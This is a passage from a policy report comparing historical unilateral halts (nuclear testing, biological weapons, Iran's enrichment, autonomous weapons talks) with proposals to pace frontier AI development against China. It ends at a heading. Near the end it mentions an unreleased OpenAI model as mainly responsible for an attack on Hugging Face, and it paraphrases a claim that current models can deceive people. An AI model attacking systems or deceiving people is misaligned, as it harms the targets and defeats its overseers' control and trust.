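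The Soviet Union had a stronger reason to break the halt, because the halt kept it behind the United States. In March 1958 a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe had told Eisenhower's government that it expected the United States to lead in nearly all weight classes of nuclear weapon by the end of the year. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. Burr and Montford attribute the halt's collapse to military pressure for testing on both sides. The collapse also came during a crisis over Berlin. If that explanation is right, the Soviet Union may have stopped testing sincerely in 1958 and still taken advantage of the halt three years later.

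Kennedy told Americans that the Soviet tests had not by themselves given Moscow nuclear superiority, though another series might. The moratorium therefore harmed the United States less than his anger suggested. It also gave the negotiators a real chance of a treaty in 1960, which they lost because of the dispute over an American U-2 spy plane shot down over the Soviet Union.

### Kennedy's pledge and the treaty of 1963

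On 10 June 1963 Kennedy tried a smaller halt, promising in a speech at American University in Washington that the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. He gave up little, because the American atmospheric series had ended the previous November and underground testing could continue. Eight days after the speech, officials were still discussing overseas atmospheric tests and improvements to the test base on Johnston Island in the Pacific, according to a list of documents in the State Department's *June 1963*.

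The Soviet Union also paused, without announcing it, according to *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (Bunn, 2023). In the State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*, however, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, referred to evidence of Soviet atmospheric tests in June. They thought the American response showed how hard it would be to act on a suspected violation, because the evidence would nearly always be ambiguous. Kennedy kept his pledge despite the suspicion.

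According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev offered on 2 July to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which he said would avoid the problem of inspections. The United States had suggested such a limited ban several times since 1959. Negotiators completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 12 days, and the three governments signed it on 5 August.

Kennedy's pledge probably helped bring about the treaty, but other causes mattered more. Leaving out underground tests removed the dispute that had blocked a treaty for five years. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had alarmed both governments, and Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, which was preparing to test its own bomb. Before Kennedy spoke, the two sides had also already agreed to hold the Moscow talks. His speech improved the mood, and Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt.

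The Joint Chiefs of Staff had learned from 1961, and in their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, they accepted the treaty on the understanding that the government would adopt four safeguards. It would test vigorously underground, maintain modern weapons laboratories, keep what it needed to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its ability to detect foreign tests. They worried most that the treaty would make the West complacent.

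To stay ready, the Air Force and the laboratories equipped three jets as flying laboratories. Crews rehearsed in the Pacific every year from 1964 to 1968, dropping instrument packages instead of bombs from B-52s, according to a history by Sandia, one of the laboratories. In 1964, the N.Z. Press Association's *Nuclear Tests* reported that officials were considering how to resume testing within two or three months of a Soviet breach. The programme ended in 1975, after Ford removed the word "promptly" from the safeguard.

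In 1962 Kennedy had said that such readiness was impossible, because nobody can keep the best scientists waiting for an experiment that may never happen. The laboratories partly solved this by giving them other work. The aircraft crews studied solar eclipses, cosmic rays and the northern lights between rehearsals, while underground tests kept the weapons designers busy. The drawback was that nuclear weapons kept improving. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made underground testing routine.

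### Osgood's theory of reciprocal restraint

The psychologist Charles Osgood had already developed a theory of how such gestures might end an arms race. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT, and explained it in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. A government first announces that it wants to reduce tension. It then announces a small step, invites the rival to respond in some way, and carries out the step as promised. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (The Harvard Crimson, 1961) reports that withdrawing from some foreign bases was one example discussed when Osgood spoke to a Harvard disarmament group in October 1961.

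If the rival responds, the government takes a larger, riskier step; otherwise it continues with small ones. Osgood's rules for GRIT, which the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes, require the initiatives to continue for a considerable time "regardless of immediate reciprocation", although people sometimes think GRIT is a simple exchange that stops at the first unanswered move. Bunn adds that Osgood would meet an aggressive act with a measured response, strong enough not to look weak.

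The same arithmetic that applied to Beijing's trust in Washington shows why a government might keep taking small steps even if its rival hasn't responded. Suppose the rival again starts out believing there is a 50 percent chance that the government is sincere. It also thinks a sincere government would have a 90 percent chance of taking each step, and an insincere one a 60 percent chance. Each step then multiplies the odds of sincerity by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. One step raises the rival's estimate only to 60 percent, but four raise it to about 84 percent. This works only if each new step would further disadvantage a government that was pretending.

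Critics doubted that trust built on small steps would survive large ones. Bidgood, who favours GRIT, cites the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's warning that it offers no assurance of good behaviour when the stakes, and the temptation to cheat, are higher. By 1980 Osgood himself had put more emphasis on protecting the country that moves first. The sociologist Horowitz objected in *Unilateral Initiatives* that the Cold War rested on national interests as well as fear, and that workers in arms factories would worry about their jobs.

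The events of 1963 match the theory quite well. Kennedy announced a limited step and invited an answer, and the two governments agreed on an emergency hotline within ten days. After the treaty they made parallel cuts in military spending, troops in Central Europe and production of nuclear material for weapons, which they discussed informally but did not verify. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who called the episode "the Kennedy experiment", thought it stalled that autumn because hopes were rising too fast, West Germany objected and an election year was beginning.

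Historians disagree about whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Bunn says Kennedy drew on Osgood's ideas. Bidgood found Osgood's book listed in Kennedy's papers, but one entry records only that a man in Ann Arbor had sent a copy. Bundy later said he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

Khrushchev also replied too quickly to test Osgood's boldest claim, that restraint can work even if the rival ignores it at first. Gorbachev provided a harder test. He stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and extended the halt several times, but the United States kept testing, and he ended the halt after about 18 months. His restraint may still have made his later offers more believable.

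### Biological weapons: a treaty without checks

On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons. He asked for nothing in return and restricted American research to defensive work, such as vaccines. Three months later he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The United States destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973.

Nixon's advisers thought that biological weapons were too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle, and that nuclear weapons would deter a biological attack. They also feared that American research would help poorer countries acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. They therefore thought the halt made sense even if no other country followed.

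Stopping first also made a treaty easier to reach. Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in the late 1960s, but the Soviet Union insisted that the ban also cover chemical weapons. It dropped that demand in March 1971, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The convention did not provide for routine inspections. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

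Soviet leaders then expanded their own programme. In the early 1970s they created Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

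Historians explain the Soviet decision in different ways. In their 2012 history of the programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas emphasise the influence of Soviet biologists, who persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would produce new weapons. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, pointed to American double agents who deceived Moscow into believing that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. If he was right about the deception's effect, Washington helped to undermine its own halt. Inspections would have helped on either account, because they could have exposed the Soviet laboratories or shown Moscow that the American ones had closed.

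The Soviet programme began decades before the American halt, so the halt did not cause it. The Soviet Union exploited the unverified treaty more than the earlier halt. The United States lost little militarily because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, but the rest of the world faced a greater risk of accidents and theft.

### The last nuclear tests of the great powers

The next round of test moratoria began before negotiations on a full ban. In October 1991 Gorbachev announced a one-year halt, and France suspended its tests the following April. In the autumn of 1992 the US Congress passed a law that stopped American tests for nine months. The law allowed up to 15 more after that, mostly for safety, and required testing to end permanently in September 1996 unless another country tested. Britain had to stop too, because it used the American site in Nevada.

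President Bill Clinton extended the US halt on nuclear testing in July 1993 and warned that he would prepare to test again if another country did. China tested that October. Clinton did not respond with a test, and talks on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened in Geneva in January 1994. China carried out six more tests before it declared its own moratorium in July 1996. France's new president, Jacques Chirac, ended the French pause and carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996.

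China and France took advantage of the others' restraint, but the United States could tolerate this because it had already carried out more than 1,000 tests, while China's eventual total was 45. Clinton also funded a large programme of computer simulation and laboratory experiments to maintain the warheads without explosions, and kept the Nevada site ready to resume testing within two or three years.

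The halts' effect on the treaty is harder to judge. China and France may have signed because they had completed the tests they wanted, in which case letting them finish helped more than the example of restraint. But the halts had made testing unusual enough that the French series provoked protests and boycotts around the world. In August 1995, before the first test of that series, France backed a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, and Clinton did the same the next day.

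All five of these nuclear powers signed the treaty in September 1996. It has never entered into force because 44 named countries must ratify it first, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. Among the five, a halt that governments meant as a step toward a treaty has had to substitute for one. None of them carried out a declared nuclear explosion in the quarter-century after signing, though American officials have accused Russia and China of very small secret tests. Burr and Montford wrote in 2003 that monitors had a high probability of detecting any test above one kiloton.

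### Iran's interim deal

Iran had already tried a halt that failed. In 2003 it agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend uranium enrichment, which produces reactor fuel or, if taken further, material for bombs. During the suspension, Iran still completed a plant at Isfahan that turns uranium into the gas needed for enrichment. Its chief negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, later told a domestic audience that the calm during the talks had let Iran finish the work. The Europeans would not accept any permanent enrichment programme, and Iran ended the suspension in stages from August 2005. By 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

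Rouhani became president in August 2013, and on 24 November Iran signed an interim deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. When the deal took effect the following January, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent and agreed to dilute or convert its stock enriched to nearly 20 percent, which is much closer to bomb material. It also promised not to start up more centrifuges at its two enrichment plants and gave international inspectors daily access to both. In return it received limited relief from sanctions, including $4.2 billion of its frozen oil revenue, paid in instalments over the first six months.

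The deal let Iran continue its "current" enrichment research as long as it did not build up a stock of enriched uranium. The word "current" was ambiguous, because research involves trying new things. In November 2014 inspectors reported that Iran had begun feeding uranium gas into a newer centrifuge, the IR-5. Some American critics called this a violation. American officials raised it with Iran, which stopped feeding gas into the machine. The two governments could contain the dispute because the inspectors had noticed the experiment early and the negotiators were still meeting.

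The parties extended the interim deal until they reached a full agreement on 14 July 2015. Under it, Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, compared with two or three months in 2013, according to American estimates.

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called the interim deal a historic mistake because it eased the pressure on Iran without dismantling its centrifuges. Supporters could answer that Iran installed thousands of centrifuges after the West insisted on zero enrichment in 2005. Rouhani's election, secret American-Iranian talks in Oman and Washington's willingness to accept some enrichment all contributed to the 2015 agreement. But the talks probably could not have lasted 20 months if Iran had kept adding centrifuges and Congress had imposed new sanctions.

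In *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (Belfer Center, June 2013), Bunn recommended that the United States begin with a unilateral gesture to Iran. The governments instead negotiated an exchange in which each could withhold its next concession if the other cheated. This arrangement did not protect the final agreement from a change of government. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the agreement's limits with advanced centrifuges that its engineers had continued to develop.

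### Why some halts lasted

| Halt | How others could check it | The rival's reply | Cost of resuming | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Distant sensors, weak for underground tests | Soviet Union and Britain stopped, France did not | High for the United States | Collapsed in 1961 |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Distant sensors | Soviet Union paused | Low, with underground tests continuing | Treaty in two months |
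| Biological weapons, 1969 | No inspections | Soviet Union signed a ban and cheated | Unimportant to the United States | The American halt held |
| Nuclear tests, 1990s | Distant sensors, much improved | Russia and Britain stopped, France and China later | Two to three years, offset by a large lead | Held without a treaty in force |
| Iranian enrichment, 2013 | Daily inspections | Partial relief from sanctions | Low for both sides | Full agreement in 2015 |

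A country that stops is exposed until it discovers that its rival has resumed and restarts its own work. In 1961 the United States detected the Soviet tests at once but needed almost eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere. The readiness programme addressed that delay. It would not have helped against the Soviet biological weapons programme, which Western governments did not understand for more than 15 years, because a country can respond quickly only to cheating it can detect.

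An AI company that kept its chips and engineers could probably restart a training run quickly after a halt. In the meantime, it could give its researchers safety and testing work, much as the aircraft crews studied eclipses. Detection is the harder problem because a secret training run produces no fallout or tremor. In that respect, AI research is more like work in a biological laboratory than a nuclear test.

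A rival's response mattered most when stopping meant giving up something valuable. Nixon could renounce biological weapons without a Soviet commitment because he thought they had little value, and Clinton could wait three years for China to stop nuclear testing because the United States was so far ahead. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 because it was behind and thought it needed more tests. China would have the same reason to break an AI halt that preserved an American lead, unless it got something in return.

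## What has happened during the talks on autonomous weapons?

Governments have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons since 2013, and no major military power has halted its work on them. A lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has switched it on. A drone that finds and attacks a tank on its own qualifies, unlike one that a pilot steers by video.

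### The moratorium that Heyns proposed

Christof Heyns (2013), a South African law professor who advised the UN Human Rights Council on unlawful killings, made the first proposal. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, he asked the council to call on all states to declare national moratoria on autonomous weapons until they had agreed on an international framework. The moratoria would have covered at least testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use. He also wanted a panel of experts to report within a year.

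Heyns acknowledged that robots wouldn't act out of panic or revenge, and that they could wait for an enemy to fire first. But he doubted that they could recognise a soldier who was surrendering, or weigh civilian deaths against a military gain. He also asked whether a machine should ever decide to kill a person, even an enemy soldier. The moratoria would give governments time to answer these questions.

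Heyns wanted them to stop early because of a problem that David Collingridge had described in 1980. People know too little about a technology's risks to write good rules before it exists, but once it exists, those who profit from it may be strong enough to prevent any rules. Heyns added that forecasts can be self-fulfilling, since armies invest in the weapons they expect to need. He put little trust in official statements that nobody planned to use autonomous weapons, because governments had once intended aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance.

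His list of activities left out research. Heyns thought the freedom of science was a powerful reason not to regulate it, and that civilian and military robotics were hard to separate because the same machine can defuse a bomb or carry a gun. Under his list, a laboratory could have kept improving target-recognition software until someone tested it in a weapon. However, a press release reprinted by Lawfare shows him making a much wider request, for a pause in "development and deployment".

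*Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (Wareham, 2013) contains the replies that about two dozen states gave in the council on 30 May 2013. Sierra Leone and Cuba supported the moratorium. Pakistan wanted to go further and ban the use of the weapons. Its delegate said experience with drones had shown how hard it is to restrict a technology once armies have begun to use it.

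None of the five permanent members of the Security Council accepted the moratorium. Britain openly opposed a ban because it considered existing law sufficient. The American delegate pointed out that the Aegis and Patriot missile defences had for decades been able to fire with only human supervision. He asked for talks in a forum that included the states building or considering such systems. China wanted further study. France said it had no robots that could fire independently and did not intend to acquire any. Russia's delegate warned that such machines could seriously weaken international law. India spoke in the debate but gave no view on the proposal.

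Heyns praised the United States for already imposing "a form of moratorium" on itself. A 2012 Pentagon directive barred developing and fielding certain autonomous weapons unless senior officials approved them. The Pentagon could therefore still approve such weapons, and it kept that option when it revised the directive in 2023.

### From discussion to an instrument

The talks moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs through separate protocols. Experts held informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal group of governmental experts took over in 2017. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

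Diplomats measure progress in such talks by the mandate, the sentence that defines what the experts are to produce. United Nations (2022) and United Nations (2025) reproduce the mandates of 2021 and 2023.

| Mandate | What governments asked the experts to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss questions about the technology |
| 2021 | Elaborate "possible measures" by consensus |
| 2023 | Formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding its legal nature |
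| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument by consensus within two years, and recommend whether it should be binding |

Governments took 13 years to move from discussing questions to working on an instrument. The consensus rule explains part of the delay. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the United States, Japan and other countries blocked any move towards binding rules at the 2021 review conference. In 2024, Russia would accept the rules of procedure for the annual meeting only if they restricted observers, so delegates had to meet informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks.

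The experts produced a draft. By December 2025 they had provisionally agreed on a description of the weapons, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has" (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). They adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, but they aren't binding. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with Russia and India among those opposed. A second passed in 2024 by 166 votes to 3. In the third, in 2025, the Assembly asked members of the convention to finish the draft "with a view to future negotiations". The United States voted for the first two and against the third.

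In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called on states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* records that several delegates were still repeating this call two years later.

### The conference of November 2026

By August 2026, more than 70 states, including 66 members of the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. In October, a group of 50 states proposed that experts negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which cites The Guardian. The United States preferred to let each state impose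 its own controls. It proposed spreading any negotiations over five years, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

When the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union, and forced the delegates into informal session. Later in the week, Russia demanded changes to passages of the draft report that were unrelated to autonomous weapons. The talks ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday.

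The conference gave the experts two more years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and campaigners complained to the Associated Press of a "watered-down mandate", according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The new mandate goes beyond the 2023 one but is far weaker than most states wanted, and Guterres's deadline will pass without a treaty.

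Campaigners blamed both Russia and the United States, but diplomats who took part told The Guardian that the Americans had looked for a compromise while Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian article, adds that China, Iran, Ukraine and other European states supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one.

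Accounts of the French and German positions conflict. Bot Mutiny lists both among the 50 states that asked for negotiations, while Antena 3 lists both among the opponents of a binding law. France was promoting a mix of binding and non-binding rules during the conference, which may explain why accounts of its position differ. India has long argued that the convention is the right forum for the subject and that a binding treaty would be premature.

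The majority of states could negotiate a treaty outside these talks without the objectors, as states did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A ban on autonomous weapons negotiated this way might make the weapons less acceptable, but it wouldn't bind the armies most likely to use them.

### What armies built in the meantime

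Heyns wrote in 2013 that nobody had deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy. The closest examples were mostly defensive, such as the American Phalanx gun, which shoots at missiles approaching a ship. But Israel already had the Harpy, which searches for enemy radars and attacks them. In 2021 UN investigators reported that forces allied with Libya's government had used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters in 2020. The investigators described the drone as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator, but they didn't establish whether it had chosen a target by itself.

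The war in Ukraine gave armies a practical reason to automate. Jammers cut the radio link between pilot and drone, often in the last seconds of an attack. Engineers responded with software that locks on to a target the pilot has picked and steers the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Heyns had predicted that states would want weapons that could carry on after losing communication.

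Ukraine's defence ministry said it bought more than 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. People piloted nearly all of the drones bought in 2024, and Bondar counted only about 10,000 with AI guidance. Most definitions of an autonomous weapon also exclude drones whose software only finishes an attack on a target a person has chosen. Letting the software choose the target may need no new hardware.

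American spending grew too. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years at a cost of about $1 billion. It delivered hundreds by the deadline, according to press reports. In its 2026 budget request, the Pentagon gave autonomy its own section for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion, including $9.4 billion for aircraft. On 30 September 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Frudd, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times, 2026).

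China publishes no comparable figures. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, its army displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles, but observers can't tell from this how much the machines can do without an operator. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so it can make decisions faster than its adversaries.

Speed can reduce human control even when a weapon isn't autonomous. Antena 3 reports that the Pentagon struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war in Iran, and that the United States and Israel have used AI targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Iran and Gaza. A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover these systems, because a person approves each target. But a person who has only seconds to approve a target may have little control over the strike. Heyns had made the same point about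 people who supervise machines that act too fast for them to intervene.

### Banning use or banning development

In April 2018, China's delegation told the experts in Geneva that it wanted a short protocol against fully autonomous lethal weapons. It then explained that the ban should cover their use but not their development. The analyst Elsa Kania pointed out that on the same day, the Chinese air force had published details of a competition for autonomous drone swarms.

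A government can accept a ban on use more easily, because it can keep its laboratories and be ready if a rival cheats. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but many members reserved the right to retaliate in kind and kept producing them. But a country can break such a ban at once, without a build-up that might warn the others.

Compliance is difficult to check whether an agreement restricts development or use. Inspectors looking for forbidden development would have to examine software in laboratories that also do civilian work. The weapons are used in the open, but a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person or a program chose the target.

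China's proposal was also narrower than it sounded. In a paper for the same meeting, China said it meant weapons that nobody could stop after launch, that killed regardless of circumstances, and that could learn to exceed their makers' expectations. Few generals would want such a weapon, and using it would often be illegal already, so China could have signed a ban on these terms without giving up much.

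### What Trump and Xi are said to have agreed

The understanding on military AI that Bessent announced after the Shenzhen meeting is also about how AI is used. He told CNBC that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted the understanding among the major achievements of Trump's trip.

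Bessent's two phrases describe different rules. If a human had to take part in every decision, a ship's gun could not fire by itself at a missile seconds from impact. A rule that covers only major actions could let a general order an offensive and have a swarm of drones choose whom to kill. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, notes that the US government hasn't explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike.

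The public evidence for the understanding is thin, since it comes from American officials and no written statement records the understanding. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting doesn't mention limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

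Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement in Lima was firmer than the Shenzhen understanding. The White House put it in writing, and it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which both leaders already wanted to keep for themselves. The Shenzhen understanding covers much more, including tasks that both armies are now trying to automate.

It doesn't slow any research. In the same interview Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead" and that its laboratories were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. American delegates in Geneva that week mentioned the presidents' discussion of human control but hesitated to accept a binding treaty.

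### Did development block the treaty?

The order of events suggests that it did not, at least at first. Britain rejected a ban in 2013, when, according to Heyns, nobody had deployed the weapons, and the United States already wanted the talks held among the countries interested in building the weapons. Russia also opposed binding rules years before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Governments that expected autonomous weapons to be useful had reason both to fund them and to resist a treaty.

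American votes in the General Assembly also fit this explanation. The United States was developing autonomous weapons both when it supported the 2023 and 2024 resolutions and when it opposed the 2025 resolution, after a change of president.

Some countries that build these weapons are open to negotiating. Ukraine, which depends on drones more than almost any other country, was at least open to a protocol in November. China was too, but that is weak evidence because it may expect a definition that excludes its own weapons, or count on Russia to block the text.

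Development has still made a treaty harder to reach. In 2013 negotiators would have had to make exceptions for a few missile defences and radar-hunting drones. Now they also have to deal with guidance software that soldiers in Ukraine rely on to get past jamming, and it runs on cheap drones from many manufacturers. A government that might once have given up the prospect of these weapons would now have to take them away from troops during a war. This is close to what Pakistan's delegate predicted.

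In 1995, members of the same convention agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had made them standard equipment. They banned the use and transfer of these lasers but not their development, and the United States cancelled a laser rifle it was about to produce. Acting early helped, as Heyns would have expected. But blinding lasers had modest military value, and the ban still allowed armies to use lasers for aiming and measuring distance. Autonomous weapons looked far more useful from the beginning, so a moratorium in 2013 would probably have attracted mainly states with no plans to build them.

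## What would a country lose by stopping alone?

A country that stops dangerous capability research while its rival continues will lose some or all of its lead, which is the time the rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. Most recent estimates put the American lead over China at about six or seven months. How quickly that lead would shrink during a halt depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American work.

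### Amodei's limit on slowing down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing AI development: the attack on Hugging Face and the growing use of AI to build its own successors.

He thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because researchers couldn't have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently on their own or deceive people significantly, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

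His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order.

1. Each leading AI company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access much like an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
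3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei says that until China joins in, the democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If they slow by more, he says, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI, quotes this passage and his conclusion that democracies need the largest possible lead to gain breathing room. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he would also keep the chip controls, protect models from theft and stop unauthorised distillation.

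Amodei fears that Chinese developers would take risks American companies are trying to avoid, and that if they succeeded, China could dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei never says which capability matters or how large a gap would be dangerous. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China has more AI in its factories. A Chinese system that could break into American weapons undetected would be a serious threat, but a slightly higher score on a general test would not.

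Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November.

### How large is the American lead?

The research organisation Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch scores models on an index that combines many tests, and measures the gap by how much earlier an American model reached the same score.

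Other estimates are close to this. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. In an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire said that a joint American and British government assessment had placed Kimi K3, probably the most capable Chinese model at the time, about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, claims it is comparable to the best American models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, is six to seven months behind in cyber abilities.

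It is less clear whether the gap is shrinking. NDTV reported a UK AI Security Institute estimate that leading Chinese open-weight models had narrowed the gap to between four and seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. But by late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* was suggesting that the gap could grow to nine months, because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips and American companies were making distillation harder. The Chinese developer Zhipu had reportedly postponed releases because it lacked chips.

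In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model only 3 percent behind the American leader on a set of tests called LiveBench, with 81.1 points against 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. That difference in points doesn't show how long the Chinese developer would need to catch up. If a test is too easy to separate the best models, their scores will converge even when the lead in months stays the same.

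Release dates also distort the estimates, because American companies often wait months to release their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to Epoch's figure, which would make the real American lead about nine months.

### How much does China gain by following?

Amodei's limit assumes that Chinese projects would continue at the same speed if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk's December analysis questions this, comparing them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. Besides copying and stealing American work, Chinese companies can wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less.

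ChinaTalk builds on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP starts from the computing power of the leading American AI companies, which is about 16 times that of their Chinese rivals, counting the chips those rivals rent abroad. If capabilities grow with computing power as they have in the past, this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments, IFP estimates that distillation lets the Chinese companies make up about six and a half months of that lead. ChinaTalk's figure of 13 to 14 months also allows for the other ways of following.

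If Anthropic's figures are right, there is good evidence that Chinese companies follow American ones. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges with its models to a single Alibaba campaign aimed at software engineering and long tasks. The White House also said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 with banned American chips in Thailand and data taken illicitly from American companies. Several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation.

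The size of the effect is much less certain. A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so IFP's figures imply that each doubling adds about 3.25 months to the American lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates the overall American advantage at nine to one. By the same arithmetic, that would give a lead of about ten months and leave only three or four months for following to explain. He also estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. That ratio would give a lead of about six months, close to what Epoch observes, and following would explain almost nothing. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the estimates vary a good deal and that the answer depends on when the comparison is made.

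ChinaTalk applies its estimate to two policies. The first limits what companies may use, such as their computing power or AI systems that automate research. This would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, because each further step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. By IFP's figures, companies that gave up half their computing power would fall back only about three months. China would also have less new work to copy in the meantime.

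The other policy lets companies keep building but makes them wait longer before releasing finished models. If learning from American releases saves Chinese companies about six months, and American companies wait an extra six months, Chinese companies lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects the real gap between the two countries to stay about the same or even widen. American companies would lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors.

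ChinaTalk concludes that the United States doesn't necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate AI. But delaying releases doesn't slow the research, and OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. By delaying releases, a country could keep its whole lead and still have the same accidents in its laboratories.

### A worked example

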